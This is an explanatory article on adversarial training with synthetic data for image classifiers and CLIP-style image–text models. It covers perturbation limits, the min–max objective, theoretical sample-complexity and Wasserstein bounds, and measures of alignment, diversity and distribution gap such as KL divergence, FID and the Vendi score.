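# Alignment, diversity and distribution gap in synthetic data for adversarial training

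## What are adversarial training and synthetic data?

Adversarial training trains machine-learning models to withstand small, deliberately chosen changes to their inputs. During training, an algorithm alters each example, within a fixed limit, to increase the model's error as much as possible, and the model then learns from the altered example. Synthetic data are images or texts that another model, the generator, has produced. Adversarial training needs far more examples than ordinary training, and good real examples are limited. A generator can make more, though not every generated image or caption helps.

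Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, and image–text models, which score how well a picture and a sentence match. These scores let people search a collection of pictures by description.

### Adversarial examples and perturbation limits

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that a change too small to see could switch a network's prediction arbitrarily. The best-known case is from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). Adding a faint pattern to a picture of a panda made GoogLeNet, an image classifier, label it a gibbon with high confidence, though to a person the altered picture looks identical to the original.

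The usual limit on such changes is a fraction like 8/255. An 8-bit image stores each pixel's red, green and blue values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by at most 8, about 3% of the full range. This is an ℓ∞ limit, which restricts only the largest single change, so the attacker may alter every pixel by up to that amount. An ℓ2 limit instead caps the overall size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

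Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why a 3% change can matter. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. The attacker raises each value that has a positive weight and lowers each value that has a negative one, so all the small changes push the sum the same way. With n input values, weights of average size m and a limit of ε on each change, the sum moves by εmn. A colour picture 32 pixels square has 3,072 values, so changes of 8/255 move the sum by about 96 times the average weight size. Random noise of the same size moves the sum much less because its changes mostly cancel out.

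Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though nonlinear, behave linearly enough for the same attack to work. They also compared defenses on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. An ordinary network misread 89.4% of the attacked digits. Training with random noise barely changed that (86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the noise), while training on attacked digits cut the error to 17.9%.

### The min–max objective

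The standard formula for adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$W_\theta(x, y) = \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\, \big[\, W_\theta(x, y) \,\big]$$

The first line defines W, the worst-case loss on one example. The pair (x, y) is an image and its correct label, the perturbation δ is the change to the image, and S is the set of allowed changes, for instance all those within 8/255. L is the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse, and θ is the model's adjustable parameters. The maximum in this line is the inner part of the problem and represents the attack, which finds the allowed change that makes the loss largest. In the second line, E is the average over the distribution D of real images and labels. The minimum in this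 line is the outer part and represents training, which adjusts θ to make the average worst-case loss as small as possible.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes every pixel value slightly in the direction that raises the loss and moves the result back within the limit if it has gone outside. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they took seven steps per image. Seven extra passes through the network for every training batch add a lot of computation, but searches with fewer steps can fail badly. At the same limit, networks trained against a one-step attack resisted that attack but had no robustness to PGD. There is some evidence that PGD comes close to the true maximum. When the same group restarted the search 100,000 times from random points around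 single images, the final losses clustered tightly.

Researchers usually evaluate adversarial training by clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the model gets right, and robust accuracy, the share it still gets right under a specified attack. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3% clean and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. With ordinary training, the same architecture reached 95.2% clean. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 98 more CIFAR-10 models from a public leaderboard at this limit. The most robust of them has 75.28% robust and 93.6% clean accuracy, the latter still below the 99.5% of the best ordinary classifier.

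The distribution D in the formula is unknown. Researchers have only a finite training set drawn from it, and they use generated data to try to fill in the rest. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) minimized a weighted sum of two losses, one for real images and one for generated images, each with its own inner attack. Their generated images have no labels, so an ordinary, non-robust classifier labels them.

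### CLIP, the contrastive loss and retrieval

Image–text models need a different loss because captions don't come from a fixed list of labels. Most of this work builds on CLIP (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*), which was trained on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. One of CLIP's two encoders turns an image into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and the other turns a text into an embedding of the same length. Both embeddings are positions in one shared space, and the cosine of the angle between them measures how well the image and text match.

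Training uses a contrastive loss. A batch of N images with their N captions gives N × N possible pairs, of which N are right and N² − N are wrong. For each image, the loss converts its similarities to all N captions into probabilities and penalises the model when the true caption gets a low probability. It does the same for each caption across all the images, then averages the two results. A low loss means that true pairs lie close together and false pairs far apart. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, and had so much data that the only augmentation they needed was a random square crop.

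CLIP's weaknesses matter beyond CLIP. Most large vision–language models use it as their image encoder, according to *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026).

Models are usually tested on retrieval, where they rank captions by similarity to a query image (text retrieval) or images by similarity to a query caption (image retrieval). Recall@1 is the share of queries for which the top-ranked item is a correct match, while Recall@5 accepts a match anywhere in the top five. The standard collections are Flickr30k, with 1,000 test images, and COCO, with 5,000. Both have five human-written captions per image.

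The min–max objective carries over, except that the contrastive loss replaces the classification loss and the attacker may alter the image, the text or both. Waseda, Tejero-de-Pablos and Echizen (2024), in *Multimodal Adversarial Defense for Vision-Language Models by Leveraging One-To-Many Relationships*, train against changes to both. Searching for word changes that maximise the full contrastive loss made a training step about 52 times slower, so they instead replace a word to pull the caption away from its image, then perturb the image to pull it away from the altered caption.

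### AutoAttack and SGA

A weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is, so robust accuracy is only meaningful if the attack used to measure it is strong. The common test for image classifiers is AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020). It runs four different attacks within the same perturbation limit, and an image counts as robustly classified only if none of them succeeds. The tester has no settings to tune, which removes a frequent cause of inflated results. When Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 published models, robust accuracy was lower than published for all but two, and more than 10% lower for 13.

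AutoAttack was still the standard tool in September 2026, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). Its result is best read as an upper estimate of robustness, because another attack may do more damage. RobustBench, the leaderboard Bunzel used, therefore also accepts results from attacks tailored to a particular defense.

*Set-level Guidance Attack* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces SGA, an attack that tests whether image–text models still match images with their captions when both are altered. Earlier joint attacks used a single image–caption pair, although several captions can fit one image. Around half of their failures on new models occurred because the altered image had moved closer to another of its valid captions. SGA instead pushes the image away from the whole set of captions.

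Waseda and colleagues tested attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 2/255 and one word per caption. On Flickr30k, an undefended CLIP model with ordinary fine-tuning had a text recall@1 of 92.1% without an attack, 75.4% under a text-only attack, 11.9% under an image-only attack and 0.6% under SGA.

Results from different attacks are not directly comparable. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports robust recall@1 on COCO of 37.9% for text retrieval and 26.9% for image retrieval, using SigLIP, a CLIP-type model. The SGA results come from a different model, training data and test, so the gap between the two sets of results is only weak evidence of which defense is better.

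### Kinds of augmentation

Augmentation means making new variants from an original image and its caption, using anything from trivial edits to large generators. Text-to-image and image-to-image methods usually use a diffusion model, a generator that turns random noise into a picture step by step.

| Kind | Starting point | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Crops and other simple image edits | Image | Cuts, flips, shifts or recolours the picture at random |
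| Word edits | Caption | Replaces, inserts, swaps or deletes words at random |
| Language-model rewriting | Caption | Paraphrases the caption without access to the image |
| Image-to-text | Image | Writes a new caption for the picture |
| Text-to-image | Caption | Makes a new picture from the caption alone |
| Image-to-image | Image and caption | Reworks the original picture, with the caption as a guide |

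Simple edits take little compute, but they stay close to what the training set already contains. Gowal and colleagues made this point about image classifiers in 2021, noting that attempts to go beyond random crops and flips, such as blending two images, had not yet improved adversarial training. They concluded that added images should come from the same distribution as the originals without duplicating them.

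Image–text datasets scraped from the web typically give one caption per image, although many captions would be true of it. Waseda and colleagues therefore use one-to-many pairing, matching each original with several variants. They usually made four variants per original, but only two for image-to-image, where two worked better. For image-to-text, they gave a captioning model four instructions, asking for the details, the main object, the background and the style. They also used four human-written captions for the same image, which are not synthetic but provide a useful comparison for the machine-made ones.

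### Three ways a variant can fail

Suppose a training set contains a photograph of a man in a street, captioned "a man wears an orange hat and glasses". A variant of this pair can have problems with alignment, diversity or distribution gap. Alignment here means that an image and a text agree in meaning, not that an AI system is aligned with human values.

A random word edit might swap two nouns and produce "a man wears an orange glasses and hat". The caption now describes orange glasses and no longer fits the photograph, so training on the pair teaches the model a false match. Waseda and colleagues observed that word edits do cause this failure of alignment between caption and image.

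"A man is wearing an orange hat and glasses" has the opposite problem. It is true, but it fails on diversity because it is so close to the original that the model gains almost nothing from it. A caption that mentioned the street would have added new information.

A text-to-image model could use the original caption to produce a new man in a new place, with an orange hat and glasses. The picture fits the caption and clearly differs from the photograph. But if it has the smooth, artificial look of a computer rendering, it also differs from real photographs in style, and a model trained on many such pictures adapts partly to that artificial style. This mismatch between synthetic and real images is a distribution gap. Waseda and colleagues saw it in their own text-to-image variants, which were diverse but often looked somewhat synthetic.

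Fixing one fault in synthetic data can cause another. The image-to-image method has a strength setting that controls how far a new picture can differ from the original, which Waseda and colleagues set to 0.5. Higher values made the pictures more diverse but also moved them away from the real distribution, and the trained model got worse.

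## What does theory require of extra training data?

Mathematical results on simplified tasks explain why adversarial training needs so much data. Other results give conditions under which generated data can replace real data, and put an upper bound on how much robustness is lost when the two distributions differ.

### Why robust learning needs more samples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, compared how many examples ordinary and robust learning need for the same task. Their Gaussian model has two equally likely classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input is a list of d numbers:

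$$x = y\,\theta^{\star} + \sigma g$$

Here θ* is the class mean, which the learner doesn't know. Its length is √d, so its entries have a typical size of 1. The entries of g are independent, normally distributed noise, scaled by σ. Schmidt and colleagues let σ grow like d^(1/4). The noise in any single entry is then much larger than the signal, but all d entries together are still enough to identify the class.

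One labelled example (x, y) is enough for ordinary accuracy. A linear classifier that sets its weights to w = yx and labels a new input x′ by the sign of w·x′ has an error of at most 1% with high probability. If an attacker may change each entry of the input by up to ε, the same method needs about ε²√d examples, and w becomes the average of yx over all of them. For very small ε, below about d^(−1/4)/4, one example still suffices. No other method can succeed with far fewer examples. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d, any learning algorithm has an expected robust error close to 50%, no better than a classifier that always gives the same answer.

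The attack on linear models described earlier explains the √d. The attacker can lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Averaging n examples gives weights equal to θ* plus noise of about σ/√n per entry. The θ* part adds about d to the score of a typical input. The noise adds nothing to the score on average, but it adds about dσ/√n to the sum of the absolute weights, so the attacker can lower the score by a further εdσ/√n. The θ* contribution exceeds this only if n is larger than about ε²σ², which is ε²√d.

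The proof that every algorithm needs this extra data has the attacker make the same change to every input in a class. When n is small, the training examples give only a rough estimate of θ*, and every entry of that estimate is smaller than ε in absolute value. The attacker can therefore subtract the estimate from inputs of the positive class and add it to inputs of the negative class. Conditional on the training examples, both classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier learned from those examples can tell them apart.

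How much extra data robustness requires depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied a model whose entries are all +1 or −1. A classifier that first rounds each entry to +1 or −1 undoes every change smaller than 1, so one example is enough for robustness as well as ordinary accuracy. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and a similar rounding step greatly reduced the number of samples needed on MNIST. It made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where a network fitted the training images fully even under attack but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly. The √d formula holds for the Gaussian model and can't be used to calculate how many samples are needed for photographs.

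### Extra samples without labels

Generated images often lack reliable labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved that in the Gaussian model the extra examples don't need labels. They used self-training, in which a classifier trained on a few labelled examples labels the rest, and a new classifier learns from those labels. This requires only as many labelled examples as ordinary accuracy does, provided that the total number of examples is within a constant factor of what fully labelled robust training needs. Wrong automatic labels cancel part of the signal, but if enough are right, the average still points towards the class mean, and the noise shrinks as examples accumulate. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) contains a similar theorem, with one labelled example and on the order of √d unlabelled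 ones.

Carmon and colleagues saw the same pattern on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos. Adding 531,000 images with their labels removed raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points. Restoring the true labels added at most one more point.

They also found that, in this model, robust learning is still possible when some of the unlabelled examples are pure noise, but it requires more data. If only a share α is relevant, the number of relevant examples needed grows by a factor of 1/α. With half the data irrelevant, training needs twice as many relevant examples and therefore four times as many examples overall.

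### Sufficient conditions for generated images

In those theorems, the useful extra examples come from the real distribution, which a generator only approximates. Gowal and colleagues therefore asked when a model trained on generated images, with labels from an ordinary classifier, can be as robust as one trained on the real distribution with true labels. They assumed that two realistic images within the perturbation limit of each other always have the same correct label. Their answer depends on the model's capacity, meaning how complicated a function it can represent.

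| Condition | What it demands | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate labels | The labelling classifier is right on every realistic image | Limited or unlimited |
| Matching distribution | Every kind of realistic image is as frequent in the generated data as in the real data | Limited |
| No sampled adversarial points | The generator never produces an image that lies within the perturbation limit of a realistic one but gets a different label | Unlimited |
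| Coverage | Every region of realistic images has some chance of appearing | Unlimited |

The proof for models with limited capacity is short. If generated and real data have the same labels and distribution, training on either means solving the same minimization problem, so the solutions are the same.

If a model has unlimited capacity, the frequencies of generated images do not need to match those of real images. A small model has to make some errors, and they will tend to fall on images that are rare in its training data. If the generator produces many unrealistic images, the model uses capacity on those and does worse on realistic ones. An unlimited model can fit every image at once, provided that no two training targets conflict. They would conflict if the generator produced an image within 8/255 of a real photograph of a cat and the labelling classifier called it a dog, because the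 model would then be trained to give both answers for the same pixels. Without such conflicts, the training loss can reach zero, and with coverage, zero loss on the generated images implies zero loss on the real ones.

Gowal and colleagues used this result to explain why even blurry random images can help. They considered conflicts unlikely in practice, because even strong attacks that can only query a classifier need thousands of attempts to find an adversarial example. Coverage is harder to guarantee, because the theorem assumes unlimited computation and capacity, while a finite sample can easily miss regions that the generator rarely reaches. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gave an earlier version of the conditions that was looser and closer to practice, in which adversarial points should be unlikely and real images should turn up often enough.

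When training mixes generated and original images, a larger share of originals makes the mixture more realistic and its labels more accurate. It also reduces complementarity, because more of the mixture repeats what the training set already contains.

### The conditional Wasserstein bound

A real generator never matches the real distribution exactly, so it helps to know how much a given gap can cost. Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, derived a bound from the triangle inequality. They measure a classifier h by its average robustness, the average distance from an image to the nearest point that h gets wrong:

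$$\mathrm{Rob}(h, D) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{x' :\, h(x') \neq y} \lVert x - x' \rVert\Big]$$

An image that h already misclassifies counts as zero. To compare the real distribution D with the generated distribution D̂, they use the conditional Wasserstein distance:

$$\mathrm{cwd}(D, \hat{D}) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\inf_{J}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\sim J}\,\lVert x - z \rVert\Big]$$

J is a way of pairing the real images x of class y with the generated images z of the same class. For each class, the formula uses the pairing with the smallest average distance, then averages that distance over the classes. The two distributions must contain the classes in the same proportions.

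Take one such pair, x and z, and let x′ be the nearest point to z that h does not assign to class y. The triangle inequality gives

$$\lVert x - x' \rVert \;\le\; \lVert x - z \rVert + \lVert z - x' \rVert$$

Since x′ is also a wrong answer for x, the nearest wrong answer to x can't be further away than x′. Averaging over all pairs gives Rob(h, D) ≤ cwd(D, D̂) + Rob(h, D̂). The argument works equally well with real and generated images swapped, so

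$$\big|\,\mathrm{Rob}(h, D) - \mathrm{Rob}(h, \hat{D})\,\big| \;\le\; \mathrm{cwd}(D, \hat{D})$$

This holds for every classifier, whatever the training method. Sehwag and colleagues used it to separate two reasons a model trained on generated images can lose robustness on real ones. The generalization penalty comes from training on a finite sample of generated images, the shortage Schmidt and colleagues described, and it falls as more images are drawn. The distribution-shift penalty comes from the gap between generated and real images. More samples from the same generator don't reduce it, but it is at most the conditional Wasserstein distance. If a share p of the data is real, this bound is multiplied by 1 − p.

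### Is the bound informative for photographs?

The bound held when Sehwag and colleagues tested it on artificial data with ten classes and 128 dimensions, where they could calculate a Wasserstein distance exactly. For photographs, the distances are much larger than the perturbations. Across the seven CIFAR-10 generators they measured, the average distance from a generated image to the nearest real one was between 8.96 and 10.10, while their ℓ2 perturbation limit was 127/255, or about 0.5. Even an attack that changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has an ℓ2 size of about 1.7.

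If the distances use the same 0-to-1 pixel scale as the limit, the bound is uninformative here. The Wasserstein distance between these finite sets of images is at least about 9, because no pairing can have a smaller average distance than matching each generated image with its nearest real one. Since average robustness can't be negative, the bound guarantees some robustness on real images only if the average generated image can withstand changes larger than 9, about 18 times the limit used in training. The nearest real image would be closer in a larger set, and the distance between the full distributions could be smaller, but it would have to be much smaller for the bound to be informative.

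Sehwag and colleagues showed that a tighter bound of the same general kind is impossible. They moved every real image part of the way towards its nearest adversarial example, which produces a distribution that reaches the bound exactly. That distribution targets one particular classifier, though, which ordinary generators don't do. They leave open whether some training method always loses much less than the bound allows.

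Average robustness also differs from the robust accuracy that experiments report. If every image can withstand changes up to size 1, average robustness is 1 and robust accuracy at a limit of 0.5 is 100%. If half the images can withstand changes up to size 2 and the other half none, average robustness is still 1 but robust accuracy is only 50%. The theorem therefore does not predict robust accuracy, but it is a reason to look for generators close to the real data, and it led Sehwag and colleagues to a practical measure of closeness called ARC.

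### Closeness does not guarantee accuracy

Work on ordinary accuracy, without an attacker, shows another limit of Wasserstein distance. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) studies two-class problems in which real and synthetic images follow the same labelling rule. It shows that ordinary learning guarantees carry over if the synthetic data cover everything that occurs in the real data and don't under-represent any kind of real image too much. If the synthetic data miss part of the real distribution, a flexible enough classifier can be almost perfect on the synthetic data and almost always wrong on the missing part, however small the Wasserstein distance is.

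Odunlami and colleagues built such a classifier using 32,200 images that four generators had made as counterparts to real ImageNet photographs. Its error was at most 0.5% on the synthetic images and 99.25% on the real ones. Networks trained in the usual way did not show this gap, and those with lower error on synthetic images tended to have lower error on real ones. The construction shows that low error on synthetic images does not guarantee low error on real ones, but it is less useful for predicting what training will produce.

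This is compatible with the bound of Sehwag and colleagues. If a classifier is right on a generated image and wrong on a real image very close to it, the generated image has an adversarial example nearby. Average robustness is then low on both distributions, as the bound requires. Adversarial training is meant to prevent such sudden switches, but only within the perturbation limit around each training image. Real images are about 9 units away and the limit is about 0.5, so the classifier's behavior in between depends on how the network generalizes. Odunlami and colleagues could restore a guarantee by assuming a Lipschitz condition, which caps how fast the classifier's output can change. The remaining risk then depends on how many real images are too far from the synthetic ones for the guarantee to apply.

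Other bounds for ordinary training use similar assumptions. In *On the Reliability of Generative Augmentation*, Abeykoon, Muia and Goldstein (2026) proved that adding generated data changes a classifier's expected loss by at most αLε. Here α is the generated share of the data, L limits how fast the loss can change with the input, and ε is the largest Wasserstein distance between generated and real data for any class. The bound in *Beyond Real Data* (2025), for mixtures of real and synthetic data, also grows with a Wasserstein distance.

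A smaller upper bound on the harm doesn't guarantee a better model. Abeykoon and colleagues compared two generators on datasets with unequal class sizes. One generator's data was consistently closer to the real data but did not reliably produce better classifiers, and older methods of oversampling the rare classes often worked just as well.

### The extension to image–text pairs

Waseda and colleagues adapted the matching-distribution condition to image–text models. Let p(I, T) be the true probability of image I occurring with text T, and p̂(I, T) the probability in the training data after augmentation. Their sufficient condition is that the two agree for every valid pair:

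$$p(I, T) = \hat{p}(I, T)$$

A dataset with a single caption per image leaves out most valid pairs, and one-to-many pairing is an attempt to add them. Waseda and colleagues describe three cases in which it fails, which correspond to the three faults in the orange-hat example:

- **Semantic mismatch.** The true probability of the pair is zero, but the training data now give it a positive one.
- **Limited diversity.** The pair is valid but adds too little variation to bring the training data closer to the true distribution.
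- **Distribution shift.** The pair matches, but excessive augmentation has moved p̂ away from p.

In the theory, alignment, diversity and distribution gap all describe how close the augmented data are to the true distribution of pairs, not to the training set. Exact copies of the training pairs have no gap to the training set, but they add none of the pairs it lacks.

Gowal and colleagues' propositions establish what follows if the distributions match, or if the weaker conditions for unlimited capacity hold. They leave open whether a particular augmentation brings training data closer to the true distribution, although Waseda and colleagues credit them with proving that added augmentations do.

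### Sufficient is not necessary

The matching condition guarantees success when it holds, but success may still be possible when it fails. In practice it always fails, because no finite dataset contains every valid pair at its true frequency. Even the original training set violates it, so a violation alone can't distinguish useful augmentations from useless ones.

Gowal and colleagues also tested a case where their own conditions fail. They trained on a million generated images labelled by a classifier with only 74.47% accuracy. Even with so many wrong labels, the generated images raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 54.44% to 58.15% for a mid-sized network and from 57.14% to 59.83% for a larger one. Labels from a 95.68%-accurate classifier raised it further, to 60.73% and 63.58%.

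In another test, images from a generator called BigGAN served as the real data. The training set was 99% blurry random images and 1% BigGAN images, which covered between zero and ten classes. Robust accuracy rose with the number of classes covered, and large networks gained more. With all ten classes, a large network was 17.37 points ahead of a small one. The training distribution was still far from matching the real one, so this supports the idea that coverage can be enough when capacity is high.

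Extra data don't have to match the original distribution in the Gaussian setting either. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studies unlabelled examples from a shifted distribution. It measures the shift as the distance each class mean has moved, divided by the distance between the two shifted class means. If this ratio is below a constant of at most 1/4, the gap that Schmidt and colleagues found can be closed with about as many shifted examples as unshifted ones. In one specially chosen case, shifted data gave a classifier at least as robust as data from the original distribution did. Deng and colleagues attribute this to a regularizing effect, in which the shifted data constrain the classifier in a way that happens to favour robustness.

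Training can tolerate only a limited amount of shift. Deng and colleagues showed that, among distributions with a ratio of 1/2 or more, the worst produce a robust error of at least 49%, about as bad as guessing. Their experiment on SVHN is consistent with this result. The gain in robust accuracy shrank as they added more noise to the extra images, moving them further from the originals.

The three failure cases for image–text pairs are therefore best treated as hypotheses about what makes an augmentation less useful. Semantic mismatch has the clearest supporting argument, because a false caption resembles a wrong label. Some mismatches are still tolerable. Random word edits sometimes break the match, but they raised CLIP's text recall@1 on Flickr30k under the SGA attack from 36.4% to 39.1%. Limited diversity fails to improve the data but doesn't necessarily damage it. For example, copying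 every pair equally often leaves p̂ unchanged.

Distribution shift is the hardest case to settle by theory. For classifiers, the unlimited-capacity result shows that a shifted distribution can be harmless if it covers the real one. Waseda and colleagues give no equivalent result for image–text models, and the classifier proof doesn't carry over directly because it relies on each image having one correct label, which lets the loss reach zero. A contrastive loss spreads probability over the captions in a batch, and several of them may be true of the same image. The best scores then depend on how often each caption accompanies each image. A generator that describes backgrounds far more often than people do could change those scores, even if the model had unlimited capacity and every caption were true.

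## How are alignment, diversity and distribution gap measured?

Waseda and colleagues measure alignment by the cosine similarity between a variant and its partner, and diversity by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between a variant and its original, averaging each score over individual items. They measure distribution gap by the Fréchet distance between the set of all variants and the set of all originals.

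### Cosine similarity and KL divergence

Alignment uses the same similarity score as retrieval. For a new image I′ with the original caption T,

$$\text{alignment} = \cos\big(f_I(I'),\, f_T(T)\big)$$

where f_I and f_T are CLIP's image and text encoders. For a new caption, the formula compares it with the original image. A cosine can reach 1, but even good image–text pairs score far lower. In the plot that Waseda and colleagues use to compare augmentations, the alignment axis runs only from 0.29 to 0.32, and the original pairs fall in that range too. The scores can rank augmentations against each other, but they aren't percentages of correct pairs.

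KL divergence compares two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here p_i and q_i are the probabilities that P and Q assign to outcome i. The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. It also depends on the order of P and Q. If P assigns two outcomes 50% each and Q assigns them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.51 in one order and 0.37 in the other.

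An embedding is a list of numbers, not a probability distribution, so it must be converted before the formula applies, and the score depends on the conversion method. A softmax can turn the list into positive numbers that add up to 1. Each embedding can also be treated as the centre of a normal distribution with variance 1, which makes the divergence half the squared distance between the two embeddings.

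Waseda and colleagues don't say which conversion they used. In an earlier version of their paper, they said they computed all three scores in CLIP's embedding space, but the version published in March 2026 omits that sentence. The guide to their public code covers attacks, models and training, but not the three measures. Other researchers can therefore check the general pattern of the diversity scores, but can't be sure of reproducing the exact values.

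### The Fréchet distance and FID

The Fréchet distance, as generator research uses it, summarises each set of embeddings by a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance. It then measures how far apart the two normal distributions are:

$$d_F^2 = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2\,(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\Big)$$

The originals have mean μ₁ and covariance matrix Σ₁, and the variants have μ₂ and Σ₂. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where σ is the standard deviation. The variants can therefore have a gap because their average has moved or because they vary less or more than the originals.

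The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), introduced in 2017, is this squared distance computed on features from Inception, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. Inception turns each image into 2,048 numbers. A lower FID means a smaller gap. Researchers routinely use FID to rank image generators, but training on images from a generator with a good FID doesn't necessarily lead to high robust accuracy. Distances in CLIP's embedding space are on a different scale, so they can't be compared with published FID values.

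For normal distributions, d_F is a type of Wasserstein distance, but the bound of Sehwag and colleagues doesn't apply to FID. The bound uses distances between images of the same class, in the space where the attacker makes changes, whereas FID uses Inception's features and ignores the classes. If a generator produced perfect cats for the label "dog" and perfect dogs for the label "cat", in equal numbers, its FID would be the same as if the images matched their labels.

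FID also depends on the number of images. Two random samples of real photographs nearly always have an FID above zero, because their means and covariances differ by chance. A covariance matrix for 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries, so estimating it from a small sample can produce a large error. Comparisons between generators are fair only if they use the same number of images from each.

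Even with unlimited images, an FID of zero doesn't prove that two distributions match. Suppose a feature is always +1 or −1, with equal probability. It has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, as does a standard normal feature, so the Fréchet distance between the two is zero. Yet most of the normal feature's values lie between −1 and +1, where the first feature has none.

### A worked example

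All three properties can be calculated exactly in a simplified model that represents each picture by two numbers, one for its meaning and one for its detail. The numbers are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. The caption gives only the meaning. Squared displacement, the squared distance between a variant and its original, replaces KL divergence.

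| How the variant is made | Average squared displacement | Squared Fréchet gap | Alignment with the caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the original | 0 | 0 | Full |
| Redraw the detail | 2 | 0 | Full |
| Redraw the meaning and the detail | 4 | 0 | None |
| Redraw the detail with its mean shifted by 1 | 3 | 1 | Full |
| Always use the average detail | 1 | 1 | Full |

Redrawing a number means picking a new value at random from the same distribution. The difference between two independent standard normal values has a variance of 2, so redrawing one number gives an average squared displacement of 2 and redrawing both gives 4. A shift of 1 adds 1 to the average squared displacement and moves the mean of the variants by 1, so the squared gap is 1.

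The last row describes a generator that produces only typical pictures. Variants differ from their originals by 1 on average, but the standard deviation of the details has fallen from 1 to 0, which causes the gap.

Redrawing only the details of a picture gives full alignment, substantial displacement and no distribution gap, so the definitions of the three properties don't require a trade-off. Any trade-off in practice comes from the generator, which can't change the details without also disturbing the picture's meaning or making it less realistic. For example, the strength setting described earlier changes a picture's content and realism together.

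In this example, the average squared displacement of fully aligned variants can't exceed 4 without creating a distribution gap. It reaches 4 if the generator reverses the sign of every detail, turning 0.7 into −0.7.

### Distance from the original is not variety

The sign-reversing generator has the highest displacement possible for aligned variants with no distribution gap, but all its variants of a given picture are identical. A generator that redraws the detail four times has an average displacement of only 2, but its four variants also differ from one another by 2 on average. A diversity measure based on distance from the original therefore wrongly ranks the sign-reversing generator as more diverse.

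Waseda and colleagues use KL divergence to compare each variant only with its original, so the score doesn't reflect how much the variants differ from each other. Four copies of the same good paraphrase would get the same score as a single copy. This matters for one-to-many pairing, where the four variants are meant to show the model four different possibilities.

The Vendi score, introduced in 2023, measures the spread within a set. For n items, it starts from a table K of the similarities between every pair, with each item's similarity to itself set to 1. The score is

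$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of K/n. The result can be read as an effective number of different items. Four identical variants score 1, and four variants with no similarity to each other score 4. If every pair has a similarity of 0.5, the score is about 2.9.

The Vendi score needs no real data for comparison, so it can't detect unrealistic variants. Four pictures of unrelated random noise could score close to 4 if the similarity function treated them as different. KL divergence has a related problem, because it increases with any change from the original, including a harmful one. In the worked example, redrawing both numbers produces twice the displacement of redrawing the detail, but the picture no longer fits its caption.

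Neither measure accounts for what a model has already learned. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Deep Generative Data*, Wang, Schmedding and Huber (2023) tested novelty more directly. They trained a classifier on real CIFAR-10 images and calculated its loss on each synthetic image, reasoning that an image with new information should produce a high loss. They also tested real images on classifiers trained with synthetic ones. Far more of the synthetic images than of the real ones had a loss close to zero, and only a small portion of the synthetic images had a loss above 1.

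Such a loss is a closer measure of complementarity than the distance between embeddings, but a distorted image or a wrong label can also produce a high loss. Low-loss synthetic images can still be useful, and adding them to the real training set improved accuracy slightly. Wang, Schmedding and Huber suggest that these images add variation within the parts of the distribution that the generator already covers.

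### What a single gap score can hide

For image–text data, measuring the distribution gap separately on images and texts can miss a complete failure of alignment. Shuffling all the captions in a dataset leaves the set of images and the set of captions unchanged. Both Fréchet distances from the original dataset are therefore zero, even though almost every image now has the wrong caption.

Measuring the gap on pairs can solve this. In the worked example, join the meaning of each picture and the meaning stated by its caption into one list of two numbers. In the original data the two numbers are always equal, so their correlation is 1. After shuffling, the correlation is 0. The squared Fréchet distance between the two sets of pairs is

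$$2 + 2 - 2\sqrt{2} \approx 1.17$$

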